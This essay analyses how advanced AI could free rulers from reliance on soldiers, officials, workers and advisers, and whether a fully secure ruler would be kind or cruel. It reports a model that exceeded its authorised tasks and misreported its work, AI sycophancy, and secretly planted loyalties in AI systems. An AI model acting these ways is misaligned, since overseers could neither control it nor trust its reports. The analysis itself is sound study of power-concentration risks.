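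A government that doesn't answer to the hungry can still choose to feed them. In 1874, when crops failed in Bihar, the British official Richard Temple imported nearly half a million tonnes of rice, and very few people starved. Other officials and the British press attacked him for spending too much. Three years later, during a famine in southern India, the government sent Temple to keep costs down, and he cut the ration for labourers on some relief works to about 450 grams of grain a day. At least five million people died in the famine of 1876–78. The hungry had no more political power in 1874 than in 1876–78, so their safety depended on what their rulers were willing to spend.

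### Living off oil

Rulers with a lot of oil can hire foreign companies to extract it and need few of their own people as workers or taxpayers. Bueno de Mesquita predicts that these rulers will shrink their coalitions of supporters when they can.

Some cross-country evidence fits this prediction. Jacqueline DeMeritt and Joseph Young (2013) found that governments with more oil and gas income were more likely to torture, imprison and kill their opponents. Matthew Fails (2020) found that oil income also tends to make dictatorships more personalist. However, Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui (2013) found that oil did not generally harm development, and that health improved, if anything, more in oil-rich autocracies than elsewhere. Oil may therefore make a ruler more willing to hurt his opponents while also paying for health care for everyone else.

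These patterns are hard to interpret because oil states differ from other states in many ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Michael Ross, who has long argued that oil harms democracy, replies that the effect appeared only after governments took control of their oil from foreign companies in the 1970s.

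The averages also hide large differences. Teodoro Obiang seized power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle, Francisco Macías Nguema, who had killed or driven out a large part of the population. Oil production grew rapidly from the mid-1990s and gave the country one of the highest average incomes in Africa. According to Human Rights Watch, in 2011 the government spent 2% to 3% of its budget on education and even less on health, while spending heavily on construction. Obiang's son, whom he made vice-president, agreed in 2014 to give up a Malibu mansion and other property to settle an American corruption case. A French court later convicted the son of laundering embezzled public money.

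Oman began exporting oil in 1967. The country had three modern schools when Sultan Qabus overthrew his father in 1970, and hundreds within twenty years. The United Nations Development Programme reported in 2010 that Oman had made more progress in human development since 1970 than any of the other 134 countries it compared. In the two decades after each country began exporting oil, deaths among children under five fell by about four-fifths in Oman and about half in Equatorial Guinea, according to rough UN estimates. Qabus also banned political parties, and his courts jailed people for insulting him.

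### Why Oman did better

Income per person does not explain the difference, because at its peak Equatorial Guinea earned more from oil and gas per person than Oman did. Oman had more time to build schools and hospitals, and Macías had left Equatorial Guinea with very few teachers or doctors. Those facts could explain a slow start, but not why Equatorial Guinea's government spent so little on health and education after the money arrived.

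The kind of threat each ruler faced may matter more. When Qabus took power, Marxist rebels controlled much of Dhofar, a southern province. He built wells, clinics and roads there to win people over. Obiang had more reason to fear a coup by relatives or officers, and clinics in remote villages do little to prevent one. This explanation fits the early 1970s well, but Qabus kept spending on ordinary people long after defeating the rebels in the middle of that decade.

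Pressure from a powerful royal family can't explain Qabus's generosity either, because he kept most of the power himself, serving as prime minister and minister of defence, finance and foreign affairs.

The ruler's character probably explains part of the difference. Qabus's father had the same oilfields and the same British protectors, but he distrusted modern education and spent cautiously. However, he had oil revenue for only three years and fell before the great rise in oil prices in 1973. Oman and Equatorial Guinea also make a good pair because they turned out so differently, so they can show that rulers with oil money don't all behave alike, but not which kind is more common.

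The Gulf monarchies also show that useful people are not always treated well. Foreigners do most of the private-sector work in Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait, but for decades sponsorship laws made it hard for many of them to change jobs or leave without their employer's permission. Citizens receive free health care, pay no income tax and often hold comfortable government jobs, although the economy depends less on their work. Rulers seem to care more about who belongs to the community than who is productive. Kuwait has around 100,000 stateless residents, the Bidoon, many of whose families have lived there for generations. The government classes them as illegal residents and denies them most of what citizens receive, although they pose no threat and Kuwait could easily afford to include them.

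### Whom these rulers still needed

Each of these governments still relied on some people. The table lists those people and, for each government, an occasion when that reliance made a difference.

| Government or ruler | Still needed | When it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold II in the Congo | Sentries, rubber buyers, Belgian loans and other states' recognition | An international campaign helped force him to give up the Congo in 1908 |
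| Russian landlords | Serfs' labour and the tsar's army and courts | The tsar abolished serfdom after Russia lost the Crimean War |
| United States | Soldiers and settlers' votes | Settlers' demand for land kept pushing the government to break treaties |
| British India | Indian taxes, Indian soldiers and London's approval | Criticism of Temple's spending in 1874 led him to economise in 1877 |
| Obiang | Foreign oil companies and Moroccan bodyguards | Foreign companies produced the oil that pays for his government |
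| Qabus | Oil buyers, British officers and Iranian troops | Foreign forces helped him defeat the Dhofar rebels |

Some of these dependencies protected people and others put them in danger. Leopold's need for foreign recognition helped end his rule, but his need for rubber led to the quotas. A ruler who needed neither would have had no reason to send sentries into the villages, but also no reason to listen when missionaries reported abuses.

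Even the richest oil monarchs worry about unrest among their subjects. In 2011, after seeing protesters overthrow the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia promised his subjects about 130 billion dollars in housing, jobs and benefits, although he needed their labour no more than before.

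## Which pressures on a ruler would advanced AI remove?

King Abdullah spent that money because crowds might have filled the squares and his soldiers might have refused to clear them. A ruler whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers might not have to pay to keep his subjects calm. He would also lose some of the reasons past rulers had for killing people. Whether his subjects would be better or worse off depends partly on which of these groups AI replaces first.

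### Soldiers who refuse

In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, commander of China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. A court sent him to prison for five years, and other officers led his troops into the city. One refusal rarely stops a massacre, but a ruler has to worry that many people will refuse together. That December the Romanian army changed sides, and three days later its soldiers shot the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu.

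AI would end this dependency only if it controlled robots and drones that could replace soldiers, and if it obeyed one person. Forethought points out that a ruler would not need to automate a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the fight. Armies already use partly autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. But *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) argued that even the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough to choose and attack targets with no human involved.

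If AI replaced soldiers, nobody could refuse an order to fire. The ruler would also no longer need to reward troops with other people's property or purge officers he suspects. We can't easily tell which change would matter more, because rulers seldom give orders they expect their troops to refuse. That means we can't count the massacres that fear of refusal has prevented.

### Officials who obstruct

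Officials can delay an order, interpret it narrowly or tell a journalist about it. According to Forethought, governments also have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. Say a tax office can audit 20,000 businesses a year, and the president wants to punish 50,000 that gave money to the opposition. He would have to give up ordinary audits for more than two years, and thousands of inspectors would know why. With AI inspectors, he could audit every business in the country and prosecute only the donors.

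To do this, AI would have to run whole agencies without people. Current AI systems do a lot of office work, but mostly under human direction. Amodei says American national security agencies use Claude, Anthropic's model, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things.

Officials can also make a ruler's policies crueller, as Soviet regional officials did when they asked for higher execution quotas. An AI system with no career to protect might have no reason to do this. Replacing officials with AI would therefore remove those who make policies crueller as well as those who are reluctant to carry them out.

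### Police who have to find their opponents

In 1989 the East German secret police had about 91,000 staff, and perhaps twice as many informers, to watch 16 million people. Cameras and software have since taken over some of this kind of work. The economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found in 2023 that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases made later unrest less likely.

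Language models can now also read what the police collect. Amodei notes that the American government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. In 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to link anonymous online accounts to the people behind them. In their best result, the models identified about two-thirds of the targets, and nine in ten of their matches were right. Older methods found almost nobody at that level of accuracy. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a user apparently linked to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help plan a tool for tracking Uyghurs' travel, though the request isn't evidence that anyone built the tool.

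Better surveillance could make a frightened ruler more dangerous before it makes him less dangerous. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 10 million are plotting against him. The table shows whom a surveillance system would flag if it caught 99% of the plotters.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are plotters |
|---|---|---|---|
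| 1 in 100 | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 990 | 100 | 91% |

A ruler who cares nothing about innocent people might arrest everyone on the first list. The second system would spare nearly all the innocent people, but it would leave almost nobody able to organise against him. It would also weaken one of the main motives for mass killing by making guerrillas easier to find.

### Workers and taxpayers

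Large workforces can strike, and their leaders have to persuade them that the work is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, as 80,000 Hours notes, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Like a stationary bandit, a government that taxes its people also has a reason to keep them productive. 80,000 Hours argues that this reason would disappear if AI companies provided nearly all of a government's revenue.

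AI would have to do physical work as well as office work, and present systems do much less physical work. Forecasts of full automation also depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every human task by 2047, but they gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2116.

Cheap robots might not end forced labour at once. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could bring below $1. A ruler who spends $3 a day to keep a labourer alive and works him for ten hours pays 30 cents an hour, not counting guards. If robots did no more per hour than people, a ruler who cared only about cost might still prefer the labourer. Once robots are clearly better, he loses the motive for rubber quotas and labour camps.

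### Advisers who lie

A dictator's subordinates hide bad news because they fear him. AI could solve this only if it had accurate information and reported it honestly. An AI system that relied on the communes' reports of the 1958 harvest would have given Mao the same false total that his officials did. Satellites can now estimate harvests without local reports, though they can't measure how much grain a family has left.

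Honest information would mainly help prevent disasters like Mao's famine. But a ruler who relies on AI may stop listening to colleagues, some of whom, like Peng Dehuai, tell him things he has not asked about.

### Rivals who may strike

Forethought argues that a ruler who took power with human help could later replace even his closest allies with AI. He would then not need to purge generals and party colleagues. Under van der Maat's theory, he would also not need a massacre to force local officials to choose sides. But he would have no reason to win over a rebellious province with wells and clinics, as Qabus did in Dhofar.

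A ruler with advanced AI might acquire new rivals in place of the old ones. Someone who built his AI systems could have made them secretly loyal to somebody else, or a hacker could take control of them. In April 2025 Forethought judged that such hidden loyalties were still basic and easy to discover, but that more advanced AI could hide them much better. Detection may improve too. A ruler who can't inspect his own software has to trust the people who can, and he may come to fear engineers as earlier rulers feared bodyguards. Foreign governments with their own advanced AI could also threaten him.

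### Death

No current AI system can stop a ruler from ageing. In an article on "stable totalitarianism", meaning totalitarian rule that lasts for centuries or longer, 80,000 Hours suggests two ways AI might solve the succession problem. AI might help invent life-extending treatments, or a ruler might give an AI system control of the army and police and instruct it to pursue his goals after he dies. Error-correction techniques could keep those goals from drifting. Both ideas are speculative. The article's rough estimate of the chance of stable totalitarianism over the next century or so is below 1%, and it is based on guesses.

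A ruler who names an heir risks being overthrown by that heir, which is known as the crown-prince problem. An AI successor would end this problem because it would not try to take power early. It would also rule out the kind of thaw that followed Stalin's death, when his successors eased repression.

### The six dependencies compared

In each case, AI would remove both a cause of cruelty and a restraint on it, though the balance between the two varies. The table groups police and informers with soldiers.

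| Dependency | What AI would have to do | Present systems | Cause of cruelty removed | Restraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Fight, guard and watch people on one person's orders | Strong at surveillance; unreliable as soldiers | Plunder to reward troops; attacks on civilians to reach hidden enemies | Refusal to shoot |
| Officials | Run agencies without people | Do much office work under direction | Zealous officials who exceed orders | Delay, leaks and resignations |
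| Workers and taxpayers | Do physical and office work more cheaply than people | Do some office work and little physical work | Forced labour | Strikes, and the ruler's interest in a productive population |
| Advisers | Gather accurate information and report it honestly | Analyse data well but sometimes flatter or mislead | Disasters based on false reports | Unwelcome advice from colleagues |
| Rivals | Replace allies and resist hackers and hidden loyalties | Can't keep a ruler in power without human allies | Purges and massacres meant to weaken rivals | The need to keep supporters content |
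| Death | Extend life or carry on a dead ruler's policies | Can do neither | Purges and wars over the succession | The eventual end of a bad reign |

All of this assumes that the AI systems do what the ruler wants and tell him the truth.

### Would AI servants be loyal?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it also tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, although it gave up less often when a task became hard.

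These accounts rely largely on the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the decision. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the newspaper that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not say which two, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, so we don't know how often the model overstepped or how serious the cases were.

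The decision is good evidence that developers can't yet count on their most capable systems to follow orders without exceeding them. This gives a ruler's subjects little comfort, because such a system might arrest more people than the ruler asked for, whereas a soldier who refuses to fire protects the crowd. If a ruler automated his police with such a system, his subjects would lose the protection that reluctant policemen gave them, and he still wouldn't have full control.

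Developers have strong reasons to stop AI systems from straying outside their instructions, since ordinary customers want that too. A system that reliably follows a hospital's or bank's instructions would probably also be more useful to a dictator, unless its developer had trained it to refuse some orders.

### Would they tell the truth?

The model Astra sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. A ruler who relied on such an account would be misinformed, just as a dictator is when a minister lies to him. The minister usually lies out of fear, though, and we have no reason to think that fear explains Astra's behaviour.

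A more familiar problem is sycophancy, AI models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train models partly on how people rate the models' answers, and in 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes prefer a flattering, convincing answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it praised users too readily. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In their experiments, people who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became surer they were right and less willing to make amends, and they trusted the flattering models more.

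A ruler may therefore end up with flattering AI advisers because he chooses them. If he gets angry at a model that tells him his dam is a mistake, the engineers who maintain the model have reason to retrain it, and their fear will then shape what it tells him. Unlike earlier rulers, he can test for this by asking many copies of a model the same question, pretending to hold a different opinion with each, and seeing whether the answers change to match. The test would help only a ruler who wants to know when he is wrong.

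### What one government asked for

A dispute in the United States in 2026 gives some evidence about what governments want from AI. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from military work, or use a law on wartime production to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products,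 and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk.

The Pentagon's stated aims were narrower than its demand. *Dario Amodei says he ‘cannot in good conscience’ bow to Pentagon’s demands* (Toropin and O'Brien, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's spokesman as denying any interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. He objected to a company dictating how the military makes operational decisions. A well-meaning elected government could reasonably take that view, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive.

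Anthropic's restrictions were also a weak check. They were contract terms, and the company could not enforce them through the software or see how the Pentagon used it. At the meeting in February, Hegseth said he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI, so one company's refusal could achieve little more than Xu Qinxian's did.

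In August 2026 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting under a different law, by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the judges thought Anthropic's training of Claude could itself constrain operations, even though the company had no access to the model afterwards.

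Part of the evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. The district court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

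This dispute is weak evidence about tyrants, because the government involved answers to courts and voters, and one court ruled against it. But it suggests that officials will treat an AI system's ability to refuse as a defect. If a constrained government puts this much pressure on a supplier, an unconstrained ruler would probably insist on a system that never refuses. Nobody in the dispute asked for a model that flatters, so we can't infer from it whether rulers would also demand agreement.

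### Rulers who still have rivals

A fully secure ruler would have lost all six dependencies. A transitional ruler would have lost some of them while other people could still remove him. AI will probably not remove all six at once, so the order matters. If AI took over surveillance and policing first, the ruler could arrest anyone without relying on reluctant policemen, but he would still fear his generals and foreign enemies. That fear would still give him motives for cruelty, and he would have lost one of the main restraints on it. If AI replaced his workers first, he would have less reason to keep his subjects healthy, but he would still need human soldiers to put down a revolt.

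The prospect of a ruler becoming fully secure may itself cause violence. A general might believe that a coup has a 30% chance of success today and will have none in two years, when robots guard the palace, and that he would be killed if it failed. He is safer waiting if he expects a 50% chance of surviving once the ruler no longer needs him, but safer attempting the coup now if he expects only a 20% chance. The ruler can work this out too, so he has reason to arrest the general first.

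The ruler could try to calm the general by promising to spare him, but nobody could make the ruler keep that promise once he was secure. A reputation for mercy would help, and so would giving the general something the ruler couldn't take back, such as a home in a country beyond the ruler's reach. A ruler who had already purged his colleagues would find it much harder to persuade anyone to wait.

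## Would complete security make a ruler kinder or crueller?

Suppose the general stays loyal or goes into exile, and robots take over guarding the palace. The ruler then has nobody to fear and needs nobody's work. How he treats people now depends on what he wants, and people who write about AI disagree about what that would be. Optimists expect most people in his position to treat others well, and better over time. Pessimists expect neglect or abuse. They disagree mainly about whether a little goodwill is enough when resources are vast, whether a ruler's values would get worse with nobody to oppose him, and how much weight to give the rare ruler who enjoys cruelty.

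Few people on either side want anyone to have such power. The optimists usually claim that one secure ruler would be less dangerous than many people with AI that could design new weapons.

### The optimistic case

Past rulers who did terrible things usually feared losing power, wanted other people's land or labour, or believed false reports. Optimists argue that a secure, rich and well-informed ruler would have none of these reasons. Their argument fits most large mass killings since 1945, which arose from wars and rivalries, but it doesn't fit the revolutionary leaders Kim studied, who were as dangerous after ten years in power as at the start.

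Optimists also think that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that in easy circumstances even a little goodwill would be enough to make them treat others well. The money experiments give this only weak support, because many leaders took money from their followers. However, a ruler who already had everything would be less tempted to do so.

One proponent guesses that if a single person held secure power over a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human, there would be a 90% to 99% chance of good results and a 1% to 10% chance of very bad ones. The proponent calls these estimates very uncertain.

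Davidson is more worried about who would take over, but agrees that security might improve some bad people. People with dark traits often mistreat others because it gets them something. A manipulative politician, for example, may lie to his colleagues to win a promotion. Once he rules everyone and machines make whatever he asks for, he has less to gain from lying, so he might behave better than he did while he was seeking power.

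This argument works better for some dark traits than for others. A narcissist may want more admiration however much power he has. Security would also not remove the sadism or vengefulness that Davidson fears. Darya Saltykova, for example, had little to fear from the serfs she tortured.

### How little generosity would cost

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that a ruler who cared even slightly about other people's welfare could give everyone a very good life, because AI might make that life so cheap to provide. The world now produces roughly 115 trillion dollars of goods and services a year, or about 14,000 dollars a person. The table shows what each person would receive per year if a ruler controlled all output and gave away a small share, assuming the population stays the same.

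| Share given away | Output 100 times today's | Output 1,000 times today's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $14,000 | $140,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,400 | $14,000 |
| 0.01% | $140 | $1,400 |

How much he would give depends on whether his own appetites fade as he gets richer. Say he keeps an amount c, gives away g, and cares about his subjects with a weight w. If each extra dollar matters less to him the more he has, we can write his satisfaction as

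U = ln(c) + w × ln(g)

He then does best by giving away a share w / (1 + w) of everything. With w at 0.01, that is about 1% of output, however large output becomes. But suppose he has projects that never lose their appeal, such as filling one galaxy after another with monuments. His satisfaction might then be

U = c + w × ln(g)

Now he does best by giving away a fixed amount, w, so his subjects get nothing extra even if he becomes a thousand times richer. A little goodwill is enough in the first case but may not be in the second.

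People's wants tend to grow with their means. A reader who replied to Davidson noted that calling air conditioning a necessity would have seemed absurd 200 years ago, and that people in rich countries still give little of their wealth to strangers. Americans give about 2% of national income to charity, and roughly a twentieth of that, or 0.1% of income, goes to international causes. In the table, a 0.1% share would give everyone today's average income only if output grew a thousandfold. The comparison is a little unfair to Americans, who also pay for foreign aid through their taxes. Each of them can also assume that somebody else will help, which a sole ruler could not.

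Even affordable generosity may not reach people whom a ruler regards as outsiders, such as Kuwait's stateless Bidoon.

### Other wishes become cheap too

Someone who replied to the essay on offence-dominant weapons objected that besides a small urge towards altruism, people have an urge to lord it over others, which in many of them is stronger. Abundance makes it easy for a ruler to feed everyone and also to humiliate them. He might do both, and require well-fed subjects to kneel when he passes. Optimists accept that he might want weekly festivals in his own honour, and think most people would find that a minor burden in return for a comfortable life. It would be, but his demands might not stop at festivals.

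According to the same reply, ordinary people won political rights because they could hurt the powerful, as when guns let peasants kill knights. Being useful was not enough, since a slave in a diamond mine is useful but has no rights. On this view, subjects fare worse as the gap in power widens. Leopold II's treatment of the Congolese fits that prediction, but Sultan Qabus kept building schools for Omanis even though they had very little power over him.

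Physical safety would not stop a ruler from caring what people thought of him. Even Qabus, after decades of security, did not tolerate insults. Optimists argue that the easiest way to be popular is to give people what they want, which would be true for a ruler who had to earn their admiration. But with advanced enough technology, he might instead alter people's minds so that they adored him, or keep some of them miserable so that he could go on rescuing them.

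A ruler could also do great harm out of goodwill. If he believed that homosexuality ruined people's lives, he might force gay people to undergo treatment and think he was being kind. He might even try to remake human character, as some Soviet leaders hoped to. Kim found that revolutionaries with exclusionary ideologies were especially likely to begin mass killings, which suggests that this danger is real. An AI adviser could correct the ruler's false beliefs about what the treatment does, but might not change his views on how people ought to live.

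### Would he want people at all?

Pessimists also point out that a ruler with AI could create beings he liked better than the people who already exist. In the discussion of Davidson, one reader argued that past conquerors treated some people well because they needed them. This reader thought Hitler might well have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with whatever he preferred.

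Another reader answered that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want concerns other people. Some want love and others want everyone to cower, this reader argued, and a machine's imitation would satisfy neither group. The first reader replied that AI companions could be funnier, braver and more attractive than any human, and that they need not be fake.

We can't settle this by looking at past rulers, because none had the option. But even if the second reader is right, the ruler's need for human company would protect very few people. Nobody can know more than a few thousand others, so a ruler who wanted companions or an audience could have them without keeping eight billion people alive. Everyone else's survival would depend on his goodwill, or on his desire to rule a large population.

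A third reader expected the people closest to the ruler to fare worst, because even very ambitious people seldom have strong wishes about what happens far away. In that case, a ruler whose territory spread across many star systems might terrorise his court and ignore nearly everyone else. But many people do have strong views about how strangers should live, and AI could enforce those views in places the ruler would never see. Rulers can also harm distant people for their resources, as Leopold did to the Congolese for rubber.

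### Would long reflection improve him?

Optimists also make a more ambitious claim, that secure power would gradually make most people better. A ruler with decades or centuries to think, and an AI that answered his questions honestly, could notice where his beliefs conflicted and correct them. When critics called him a tyrant, he could consider whether they were right, because they could not threaten him. His grudges would probably fade within a century. Optimists think most people would end up wanting others to be free and happy, while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects.

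*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* applies a similar idea to a living autocrat. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is roughly what a person would want if he knew more and had thought for longer. The essay suggests that people often assume a political enemy is evil in every way when he is evil only in some. This is a fair warning against treating every dictator as a sadist, but it doesn't show that further thought would remove the traits that made a dictator dangerous.

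There is some evidence that people improve with age. In 2006 Brent Roberts and colleagues combined 92 samples of people followed over time, and found that on average they became more conscientious and emotionally stable. But those people may have changed partly because they had employers, partners and friends who could object to their behaviour or leave. Autocrats became more repressive towards the end of long reigns, though they were often old and had enemies.

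Critics of the optimistic view doubt that comfort leads to moral growth. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and many try entertainment before they do. A ruler with unlimited entertainment might never get past that stage. We would not expect a three-year-old to grow into a wise adult if an AI did whatever the child asked and the child never had to share or wait. It isn't clear why a fifty-year-old would develop much better under the same conditions.

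Unlimited time doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that on any given day there is a chance a that the ruler sits down with his AI and seriously examines his values, and a chance b that he does something to rule this out for good. He might, for example, have the AI remove his capacity for self-doubt. The chance that he examines his values first is approximately

a / (a + b)

If a ruler has a one in a thousand chance each day of reflecting, and the same chance of taking an irreversible step, he will almost certainly do one or the other within ten years, but either is equally likely to come first. If the irreversible step is ten times less likely on any given day, he has a 91% chance of reflecting first. More time makes it more certain that one of them will happen, but it doesn't improve the odds that reflection comes first. Optimists who expect a good result eventually are therefore assuming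 that a ruler would rarely take irreversible steps. They may be right, since such a step would mean giving up some freedom, but people do give up freedom when they make vows or join strict religions.

The result would also depend on whether the AI flattered the ruler, which it might do without being told to. Present models flatter people who never asked for it, and a ruler choosing between two advisers might keep the one he enjoyed talking to. Optimists argue that a superintelligent system would flatter him only if he ordered it to, and that he would remember giving the order.

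Even an honest adviser would have to choose which questions to raise. One might keep pointing out contradictions in what the ruler said, while another might encourage him to study Confucianism or Christianity. Both could tell him only true things and still lead him to different values, so the people who trained the adviser would have a large influence on which values the ruler adopted.

Reflection can also make a bad person worse. It tends to make people's values more consistent, and a man who mostly wants to hurt a particular group could become more consistent by giving up his occasional pity for them.

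With a single ruler, there is also only one chance that someone in power will reach good moral views. Suppose that one person in a thousand would reach the best view after long reflection. A randomly chosen ruler would have a 0.1% chance of reaching it, while a group of 10,000 would probably include about ten people who would. Those ten would not control everything, but they could argue with the others or trade with them for some influence. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that, if powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do, the best number of them is about 10,000 to a million. The estimate considers only the benefits of moral diversity, and the paper notes that considering fairness and who tends to win concentrated power would probably favour sharing power even more widely.

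### Who would win a contest fought with AI?

How a ruler would behave after taking power also depends on what kind of person gains it. The essay on Putin accepts that autocrats are more likely than other people to be evil, but argues that they must be selected mostly for competence. Even if that is right, selection for competence is less reassuring than it seems.

In the invented contest described earlier, ruthless people made up 1% of the 100,000 entrants and 45% of the 18 winners. Narrowing the field that much takes about 12.4 halvings, which is a measure of how selective the contest was. By the standard formula from information theory, the rise in the share of ruthless people accounts for only about 2 of those halvings. The other 10 could all reflect competence or luck, and nearly half the winners would still be ruthless.

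A better reason for hope is that a struggle fought with AI might reward different traits. Winning might depend less on skill at intrigue and a desire to dominate, and more on understanding the technology and how much was at stake. If a ruthless person's overall advantage fell from a factor of 81 to a factor of 3, the share of ruthless winners in the example would fall from 45% to 3%.

This hope has two problems. First, the people likely to control the most advanced AI first are heads of government and company executives, who have already won ordinary contests for power. Second, whatever skills the struggle rewarded, somebody would still have to decide to take power from everyone else, and most people with scruples would presumably decide against it. A decent person might go ahead if convinced that somebody worse would otherwise win, but a vain or frightened person could easily come to believe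 the same thing. Nobody has yet seized a country this way, so we can't check what kind of person would succeed.

### How much weight do rare sadists deserve?

Optimists mostly agree that a true sadist with absolute power would be a catastrophe. They think such people are rare, perhaps fewer than one in a hundred, though more common among the powerful. Whether the chance of getting one stays within their range of 1% to 10% depends on how much sadism, or some trait that tends to accompany it, helps people win power, and nobody has measured that either. If one contender in a hundred is a sadist, the chance that a sadist wins stays below 10% only if each sadist is less than 11 times as likely to win as each other contender. If one in two hundred is, the limit is about 22 times.

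Even a small chance of such a ruler could outweigh all the good outcomes if he were bad enough. Take a world with no people in it as zero, and say that a good outcome is worth 1 and a very bad one is worth −B. If the chance of the very bad one is r, and we ignore everything in between, the gamble is better than nothing only if

(1 − r) > rB

| Chance of a very bad ruler | The gamble is worse than nothing if his rule is more than |
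|---|---|
| 1% | 99 times as bad as a good outcome is good |
| 5% | 19 times |
| 10% | 9 times |

People disagree widely about how large B could be. A ruler who enjoyed suffering could use AI to keep victims alive and in pain for far longer than any torturer has, and he could create more victims. Someone who thinks such suffering is much worse than an ordinary good life is good may reject the gamble even at 1%, while someone who thinks great happiness could balance equally great suffering might accept it at 10%. Evidence about dictators wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about how to weigh suffering against happiness.

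Sharing power among a small group might reduce this risk, depending on the group's rules. Suppose ten people control the AI and each has a 5% chance of being a sadist. If any of them can use it alone, there is a 40% chance that a sadist can use it. If all ten have to agree, sadists control it only if all ten are sadists, and the chance of that is about one in ten trillion. According to the essay on offence-dominant weapons, a few altruists in such a group could also secure a good life for everyone, provided they could retaliate against colleagues who tried to stop them.

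These figures assume that the ten people are drawn independently from the population. People who seized power together would have chosen one another, so they would probably be much more alike, and some might go along with a cruel colleague to avoid conflict.
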